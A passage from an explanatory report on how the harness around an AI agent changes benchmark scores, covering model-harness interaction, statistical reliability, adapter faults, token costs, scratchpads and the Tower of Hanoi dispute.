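|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces results of published papers | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific research code | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
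| τ-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs Python projects | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Carries out long web searches | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
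| Online-Mind2Web | Operates live websites | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks agents reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, but reliability for ranking the underlying models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise model reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and even with unlimited tasks it would remain almost useless for ranking models in general.

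Hardy and colleagues also define an inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between the models' results in two harnesses on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These values nearly equal the reliabilities for ranking models, as the formulas imply when each model runs in a single harness. The low figures therefore reflect the usual practice of using one harness, and adding more should raise them. The formula implies that four similar harnesses would raise the reliability from 0.33 to about 0.66 on GAIA, but only from 0.151 to about 0.42 on Online-Mind2Web.

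The choice of harness also affects which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in this respect. A total score can therefore hide a component's effects. For example, a notes file could help the login agent repair ten bugs it used to fail on but make it fail on ten others, leaving the total unchanged. A tester would discover this only by comparing results with and without the file, task by task.

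A claim about general ability also needs tasks of several kinds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using just one, raises the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. As a check, they compared their estimates of model ability with results on four other benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for simple average scores. Their estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but the advantage was not large enough on any of them to rule out chance, and three of the benchmarks had only six or seven models in common with the leaderboard.

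Some of the reliability estimates rest on very little data. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, and few models ran in every harness available to them. The number of combinations on USACO implies that only one of its 13 models ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 did. The interaction estimates for those benchmarks must depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. Even on Online-Mind2Web, where most models ran in both harnesses, the 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores from four harnesses and four benchmarks, and its estimate was also imprecise, at 0.25 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

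The harnesses are not a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark, and results from two general-purpose harnesses might agree more closely. One of the three harnesses for τ-bench Airline gives the model worked examples, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that these overlap with the benchmark's test tasks. If some models copy from examples better than others, the overlap would look like an interaction between model and harness.

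Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the worked example were closer in ability, with a model variance of 0.25 instead of 1, 100 tasks in one harness would give a reliability of 0.32 instead of 0.65. A benchmark that cannot separate this year's leading models may still separate a strong model from a weak one. Even a perfectly repeatable ranking can measure the wrong thing, such as which models have already seen the answers.

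### How large the interaction is

Two recent comparisons appear to contradict each other about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, find that scores vary 7.8 times as much across harnesses as across models, measured by variance. Their experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination, and gave these percentages:

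| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The studies' designs explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and built harnesses that ranged from one with no retries or checks to one with both. The Harbor comparison used existing harnesses, such as Codex and Claude Code, and models that differed much more in ability. A tester can get almost any ratio by choosing which models and harnesses to include. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models, and say their ratio is not universal.

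Neither ratio shows whether a ranking of models will hold in another harness, because that depends on how model and harness interact. The Harbor analysis has no interaction term. Applied to the invented table, it would show no difference between the models and a small one between the harnesses. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts success on coding tasks, also assigns separate abilities to the model and the harness, so it can predict results for combinations nobody has run. But given the first three scores in the invented table, adding separate effects would predict 68 for model B in harness 2, where the actual score is 52.

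In Zhang and colleagues' grid of nine averages, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variation, the interaction between model and harness for 9%, and the model for 3%. If all the models shared a harness, the harness effect would not change their ranking, but the interaction would, and it accounts for about three times as much variation as the model does. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, the most that three models in three harnesses can produce. But the margins are thin. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by one success in 200 runs. If Kimi had succeeded two fewer times, two of the six reversals would disappear.

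Chance can distort results throughout this literature. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that the studies that swap whole harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once or twice. It also cites a comparison on GAIA by Starace, who fixed the analysis in advance and found a statistically significant interaction between model and harness. The interaction therefore seems real on at least some benchmarks, but most estimates of its size are rough.

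### One harness, several harnesses or disclosure

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) want researchers to compare models in one standard harness. They liken this to a wind tunnel, in which engineers keep the air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing differs. Without such control, a harness developer's minor decisions can look like differences in the models' ability. For example, a strict harness rejects a tool call that contains a stray comma, while a lenient one repairs it, so the same reply can ruin a run in one harness but not the other.

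Zhu and colleagues would number each version of the standard harness and avoid comparing scores across versions. They reject using a commercial agent such as Claude Code as the standard because its maker has tuned it for its own models. A competitor's model would then be scored on how well it works with a harness designed for other models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives another reason for a standard harness. Developers who customize the harness for each model may end up adjusting it until the test score rises, which makes the models hard to compare.

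The drawback is that the result may hold only in the chosen harness. In the invented table, model B would win every properly controlled comparison if harness 1 became the standard, and model A would win every one if harness 2 did. Zhang and colleagues object more generally that any standard contains design choices that favour some models. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that researchers could build their own harnesses and still get directly comparable scores if they keep the same model interface, tool handling and memory format. That seems too optimistic, since the harnesses could still differ in their prompts and retries, which may suit some models better than others.

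Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models in several harnesses when the claim is about the models. Of the three remedies, only this one measures the interaction between model and harness, and it can improve a ranking without increasing the number of runs. Zhang and colleagues describe the smallest acceptable version, a grid of two models and two harnesses with the same tasks, task order, grading and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses have to differ in something likely to matter, such as how they compress the context or recover from errors.

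Besides the engineering work, it is hard to decide which harnesses to include. Averaging in a harness that nobody would use can needlessly lower a model's score, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are. A compromise is to try several and then standardize on one that suits all the models about equally. *When Agents Fail* (2026) identifies OpenCode as a candidate for the three models it tested, but also finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

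At a minimum, Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" that describes the limits on steps and time, the tools, the handling of context and memory, the rules for retries, the logs, the checks on outputs and the agent's permissions. The login agent's card would mention its notes file, for example. This disclosure takes little work, leaves developers free to improve their harnesses, and gives others information they need to repeat a test.

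But a card does not show what the score would have been in another harness. A developer could also try ten harnesses and disclose only the best, and Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Gorinova and colleagues go somewhat further, asking for details of the system and at least one ablation of a part other than the model. For model A in the invented table, such an ablation would show that harness 2 adds 10 points, but only a test with a second model would show that the gain does not carry over.

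These proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues want a standard only for comparing models and expect commercial agents to keep changing, while Zhang and colleagues accept a single shared harness as one valid method if testers disclose it. They differ mainly on whether the interaction between model and harness is small enough for one harness to stand in for others. Hardy and colleagues' data suggest that it is small enough on CORE-Bench Hard but not on Online-Mind2Web. A tester with a new benchmark could therefore run a small grid of models and harnesses first, then spend the rest of the budget on more tasks if the interaction is small or on more harnesses if it is large.

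A company choosing an agent can avoid most of this dispute because it needs to compare only the agents it might install. It should compare them on its own kind of work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested five models in six harnesses on three benchmarks, and for four of the models the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The company also has to repeat the comparison when it replaces an agent's model, since a harness that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

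## How much the harness changes the score

In recent studies, changing the harness but not the model has shifted scores by anywhere from almost nothing to 74 percentage points. Differences in study design explain much of this variation, but some combinations of model and harness do work far worse than others.

The 74-point gap comes from *When Agents Fail*, in which the model MiniMax M3 averaged 12.7% in the harness Pi CLI and 87.0% in Codex on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long histories. Other comparisons also report large effects. *Harness-Bench* uses office and software tasks, such as collecting documents or reviewing expenses against a policy. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs from 43 software projects. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) pre-registered the comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting data. *How good is your harness?*,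 a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, analyses results on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and estimates that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model.

Other studies found little effect. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional work from 55 fields. Scores differed by at most 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, but by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general-purpose harnesses. Liu and Han later reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that swapping the harness changed about as many results as rerunning the same one.

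| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs of each combination | Gap between best and worst harness for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Fail* | 3 or 4 | 4 | Six benchmarks with 30 to 400 tasks | 4 | 2.5 to 74 points, depending on model and benchmark |
| *Harness-Bench* | 10 | 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 350 | 3 | 10.2 points for GLM 5.1, at least 24.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash |
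| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139 | 3 | Up to 28 points |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 | 5 | Over 1,000 in the benchmark | Mostly 1 | 4.9 points |
| Liu and Han | 7 on the hard tasks, 4 on the rest | 3 | 45 hard, 445 others | 1 to 3 | Up to 14 points on the hard tasks, up to 9 on the rest |

Estimates have also changed between versions of the same benchmark. In an earlier version of *Harness-Bench*, with 106 tasks and six harnesses, the best and worst harness averages were 23.8 points apart. In the current version, with seven harnesses, the gap is 6.6 points, and the top five are within a point of one another. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a gap of 27.4 points between harnesses and 29.4 between models for the earlier version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

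### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Liu and Han used reruns to measure how much scores can differ by chance alone. They tested Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, without web access because agents in early runs had looked up the published fixes. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file-editing tools and automatic compaction, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and never shortens the history.

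When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison can ignore the tasks on which they agree. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first harness solves, $c$ the number that only the second solves, and $n$ the total number of tasks. The difference in score is $(b-c)/n$, and the flip rate, the share of tasks with different outcomes, is $(b+c)/n$. If the harnesses are equally good, each flipped task is equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test uses this assumption to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

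All three harnesses completed 391 of the easier tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved, a net difference of 8 tasks, or 2 percentage points. If each harness were equally likely to win each of those 14 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time. The result therefore just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, even before correcting for testing several pairs of harnesses.

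With 45 tasks, the test has very little to work with. Two runs typically disagree on about six of them. If all six favour the same harness, the probability under chance is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1%, which is barely significant. With five out of five, it is 6.3%. Liu and Han calculate that at this flip rate, 45 tasks reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time. On the larger set, they can detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A rough formula for the difference $d$ that a test detects with that probability is

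$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}},$$

where $f$ is the flip rate. With $f = 0.14$ and $n = 445$, it gives 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.2 from their exact calculation. The company Zhipu AI advertises a 2.4-point advantage over Claude Code for its own harness. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,900 tasks at the same flip rate.

On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for reruns, 13% for harness swaps and 26% for model swaps. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun, and less similar ones after a model swap. A harness swap can still change the score even if it flips no more tasks than a rerun. Suppose an agent solves a quarter of the tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the rest. A rerun would flip 12.5% of all tasks. A better harness that raised the success rate on the uncertain tasks from 50% to 70% would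 also flip 12.5%, but the score would rise by 5 points because more tasks would flip from failure to success than the reverse.

The paired differences are therefore more informative than the flip rates. On the larger task set, eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model had 90% intervals within 5 points of zero. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that Claude Code, the more elaborate harness, has no large general advantage, at least for repairing Python projects.

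Repeat runs also showed that a significant lead in a single run can be misleading. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, OpenCode scored 3.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant lead. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

*Harness-Bench* ran each combination once and reports the gap between the best and worst of seven harnesses, so some gap would appear by chance even if all seven were equally good. If its flip rate were also 14%, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would differ by about 4 points on average in the share of tasks they completed fully. The 13.5-point gap it reports on this measure for GLM-5.3 is too large to dismiss as chance, but a 5-point gap could easily be chance. The comparison in *Agents' Last Exam*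 has the same problem, because the scores of twelve models tend to span a wider range than those of five harnesses even if models and harnesses vary equally.

METR's comparison used a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. METR recalculated it on many random resamples of its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of resamples. Triframe is a harness that generates several possible actions and executes the highest-rated one. Neither difference is statistically significant. A moderate advantage remains possible, and METR thinks that better prompts, such as encouragement not to give up early, could improve the results of Claude Code and Codex.

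### Faulty connections, limits and tools

Testing a harness requires an adapter, the code that starts the harness, supplies the task and passes the result to the grader. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 three times with each of two adapters, and it scored 19.3% with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one. (The earlier version of the study reported 19.1% and 73.4%.) With the bare adapter, the grader could not apply the agent's fix to the repository in 69.1% of tasks. The agent solved about 63% of the remaining tasks, not far below its score with the full adapter, so most of the 52-point gap seems to come from fixes that the grader could not apply. The full adapter avoids this problem by collecting the edits directly from the repository, whatever the agent writes in its final message.

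Liu and Han found a smaller problem of this kind. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails without internet access. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, installing the program in advance raised the score by 11 points on the hard tasks but only about 2 on the larger set, so some of the 11 points were probably due to chance. METR's scoring code initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Without reading the transcripts, METR would have counted those rejections against the harness.

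A limit inside the harness can have a similar effect. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. When a reply reached the maximum length, OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code had replies cut off in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue, and lost only one attempt that way. Excluding the tasks on which a harness hit a limit reduces OpenCode's deficit to between 3 and 5 points. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, although chance would produce a difference like this about 8% of the time.

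The lower success rate counts as a harness effect in a comparison of products, because anyone who uses OpenCode with that model gets it. It is weak evidence that OpenCode's general design is worse, since a later release could change how it handles long replies.

Starace's 28-point gap also depends on details of the set-up. On the harder of two levels of GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a plain ReAct loop and 84% with a harness that had separate planning, acting and rating roles. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other harness had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap reflects differences in both the loop and the tools. An error in Anthropic's interface also disrupted many of the Opus attempts. Excluding those attempts gives a gap of 28 points, while counting them as failures gives 14. Excluding them removes a technical fault, but it may also remove harder questions if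 those needed the faulty web tool more often. The interaction between model and harness was significant whichever way Starace treated the errors.

### Differences between tasks and models

*When Agents Fail* repeated every combination four times, so its largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On LOCA-Bench, Codex beat the next-best harness by 15 to 63 points, depending on the model. On VitaBench, which tests customer-service conversations, the best and worst harnesses were only 4 to 11 points apart for any model. On 45 software repairs, Codex was the weakest harness for two of the models. With Kimi K2.7 it solved 10.6%, compared with 48.9% for OpenCode. These results suggest that the choice of harness matters more on tasks with long histories, probably because each harness manages the context differently, but that an advantage on such tasks does not carry over to others.

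On Terminal-Bench, how much the harness changes the score can depend heavily on the model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) ran one fixed model in several standard harnesses on part of the benchmark. The model solved 60.7% of the tasks in OpenCode and 36.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the same two harnesses on 50 tasks from a newer edition, and it solved 20 and 19. *When Agents Fail* tested four harnesses on Terminal-Bench, and their scores differed by only 2.5 points with the same Qwen model but by 18 points with MiniMax M3.

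The public Terminal-Bench leaderboard requires five attempts at each task, and Guo and colleagues note that the gaps between harnesses are much larger than most entries' standard errors. But according to *Meta-Harness* (2026), several teams optimise their harnesses directly for this benchmark. It also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the 81.8% score of the harness ForgeCode from the published code. The large harness effect in *How good is your harness?* may therefore partly reflect tuning to the benchmark's 89 tasks, and such tuning would help less on other work.

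In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores, which include partial credit, tended to vary less across harnesses (a correlation of −0.76 across ten models). This may be because stronger models can recover from awkward tools or a poor summary. The evidence is weaker for fully completed tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but the share of tasks it fully completed still varied by 9.1 points across harnesses. Starace predicted smaller gaps for stronger models but found no such pattern on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 for Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Opus 4.7. A very strong model can also appear unaffected by the harness because the test is too easy for it. In Liu and Han's data, Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the 391 tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to help.

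Averages over models can hide gains and losses that cancel out. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points on average across seven models, but the differences for single models ranged from −14 to +9 points. The largest was OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This lead probably overstates the true effect, because it was the largest of 21 differences. With the same model on the larger task set, the lead was under 2 points. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B is better established, because it comes from ten times as many tasks and has a plausible mechanism.

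A few failures can also inflate an average or a range. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, but between 58.3 and 65.1 in the other five harnesses. Most of the 39-point gap therefore comes from two bad combinations rather than from differences among harnesses in general. *Harness-Bench* also compared using the best harness for each model with using one harness for all models. Choosing each model's harness on one set of tasks raised full completion on other tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but hardly changed average scores. A company may therefore gain much more from avoiding a combination that fails than from finding the best of several that work.

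### Tokens and money

Harnesses with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest. Each solved task cost 4.28 Chinese yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, though their success rates did not detectably differ. With Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs per attempt were within 10% of one another.

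The reason is that every prompt repeats the earlier ones. If $P$ is the length of the initial prompt, $g$ the number of tokens each step adds and $N$ the number of steps, the total input is roughly

$$NP + \frac{gN^2}{2}.$$

Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code 104. Because the history term grows with the square of the number of steps, the formula gives about 10.5 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.9 million for Claude Code, ignoring compaction. The two cost nearly the same, at 1.02 and 0.98 yuan respectively, partly because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

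A more expensive harness does not reliably complete more tasks. In *Harness-Bench*, Nanobot with GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, running GLM 5.1 on all 350 tasks cost \$86 in GenericAgent, which solved 220 on average, \$389 in Hermes Agent, which solved 256, and \$525 in nanobot, which solved 240. Moving from GenericAgent to Hermes Agent cost about \$8.50 for each additional bug solved, while nanobot cost more than Hermes Agent and solved fewer bugs.

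A simple loop is not always cheaper to run. On Starace's harder questions, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for a harness that wrote a plan first. Newer releases may also add cost without improving results. Liu and Han tested a year-old version of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and it solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 for the current version. The older version cost 44% as much, mostly because it did not use the model's extended reasoning by default.

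Average token use needs to be interpreted as carefully as average scores. *When Agents Fail* reports that when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repaired software in Pi CLI, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total, so one or two more or fewer such runs could change the average considerably. Low token use can also be a sign of failure. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 used few tokens in Codex and Pi CLI but scored only 12 out of 100 in each, compared with 70 in OpenCode.

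When a test limits the number of tokens, it is also hard to separate an agent's success rate from its token use. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three harnesses all solved about 83% of the larger task set in the first run. The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting any attempt that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. The agents might have worked differently if they had known about the limit, so these scores don't predict how they would perform under one. But they show how a tight limit can make a difference in token use look like a difference in ability. METR checked for this by raising the limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

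## Scratchpads: telling inability from lack of working space

An agent may score poorly because the model cannot do the task or because the harness gives it too little room to work. Similarly, a student who fails to solve a mathematics problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper, which shows that she knew the method and only lacked a place to write down intermediate results. Repeating the agent's test with a scratchpad can help distinguish the two causes, but only if the scratchpad leaves the work under test to the model. If the scratchpad does some of that work, as a calculator would for the student, a higher score does not show that the model could do the task itself.

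### Competence, performance and auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the student as one example in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* to distinguish competence from performance. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They cite Firestone (2020) for the more common definition of competence, the internal knowledge behind an ability, but avoid it because critics might object that only people have knowledge in that sense.

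Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats, or fall short of it, as when a student who knows the material is too nervous to answer. Researchers often warn that a model's high score may hide a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers are rarely as cautious about low scores.

An auxiliary factor is anything that affects performance without being part of the competence under test. A task can make extra demands, such as interpreting an awkward question. The test can allow too little computation, such as by requiring an immediate answer with no written steps. One mechanism inside the network can interfere with another, as when memorised answers override a general method the network has also learned. A scratchpad can help when a task makes extra demands on memory or the test allows too little computation.

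Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the same abilities with more and less demanding tests. To test grammar, for instance, they either compared the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence, or asked the model which sentence was better. Asking is more demanding because the model also has to interpret the question. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A test can be made less demanding in this way without becoming more lenient. For example, taking sums out of a story removes the need to interpret the story but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier.

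Whether a scratchpad removes an obstacle or performs part of the ability being tested depends on the claim. Suppose a model adds 29 and 57 correctly only when it can write down the carried 1. If the claim is that the model knows how to add, remembering the carry is an auxiliary demand, and the scratchpad removes it. But remembering the carry is part of the ability if the claim is that the model can add without written steps, so the scratchpad then performs part of what is being tested. A calculator would do the whole addition in both cases, but it would be a reasonable aid in a test of whether the model can tell which numbers in a word problem to add.

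It can be hard to decide what counts as an auxiliary demand. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people at completing analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf treat the counting as an auxiliary demand, but finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is arguably part of applying the analogy. A tester could ask the model for the next letter in the scrambled alphabet without posing an analogy. If the model fails, its failure on the full task is weak evidence about its grasp of analogies.

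### Checking whether the model lost a fact

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, built a test that separates lost information from missing ability. The model sees a fact early on and, after a series of routine steps, has to choose among ten actions. The right choice depends on that fact. One harness kept the full history, while another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, so the fact had dropped out by the time the model needed it. In one version of the task, the model could look the fact up again.

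With the full history, OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes of each version. With the shortened history, it chose correctly in all 200 when it could look the fact up but in only 15 when it could not, which is close to guessing. As a control, Lencevicius repeated the fact when the model needed it, and the model chose correctly every time. Without this control, a tester could not rule out that the model had trouble using the fact. A small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, showed the same contrast, except that it chose no action when it had lost the fact.

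Inviting the model to take notes solved only part of the problem. When Lencevicius added a sentence to the instructions telling gpt-6-luna to include in its replies anything it wanted to carry forward, the model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 43 of the 200 episodes, and the model was right in all 43. In the other 157 it was right 14 times, again about what guessing would give. So the score mainly reflects how often the model wrote the fact down, and would be a poor estimate of how well it can use a fact, even though it had a scratchpad.

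### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Repeating the needed fact is easy when there is only one, but in a long puzzle the model needs different information at every move. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about what models' failures on such puzzles meant.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, with $M(1) = 1$, which gives

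$$M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models had to list every move without tools. A simulator checked each move and accepted any legal solution, even if it was longer than necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a large scratchpad of up to 64,000 tokens. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in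 the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a limited ability to carry out exact steps.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, listing the moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens.

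Lawsen gives no success rates and acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, since he estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks. He suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to become too long, and he quotes one model's output that says this. But stopping early would leave an answer incomplete without introducing a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255.

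Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it completes the shortest solution with probability $q^{2^n-1}$. To succeed half the time, it must get 99.7% of its moves right with eight disks and 99.998% with fifteen. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results well. If the first mistake with eight disks comes after about 40 moves on average, a model with the same error rate would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude almost always completed them. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise as the puzzle grows. Random variation in the replies does not seem to be the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

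Two later studies reduced how much the model had to write or remember. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, in ten trials at each size. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) provided a tool that moved a disk, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. With this tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer disks than when they listed all the moves at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the moves they had made from it.

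Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they gave the tool only to versions of the models that do not write extended reasoning. Working step by step may also have made the task harder, because a model that lists all the moves at once can perhaps reproduce a solution from its training data. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only one model. Still, neither study found that more working space helped, which counts against lack of space as the main cause of failure at eight disks. All the models date from 2025, so the size at which they failed is weak evidence about current models.

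Apple's paper also included a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the paper's original version counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. The revised version leaves these cases out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Testers therefore need to confirm that a task has a solution under the given conditions, and cannot assume that a longer solution is harder to find.

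### What a program shows and what a list of moves shows

The tests of the Tower of Hanoi left different parts of the work to the model.

| Format | Supplies the method | Keeps track of the disks | Chooses or computes each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of moves | Model | Model | Model |
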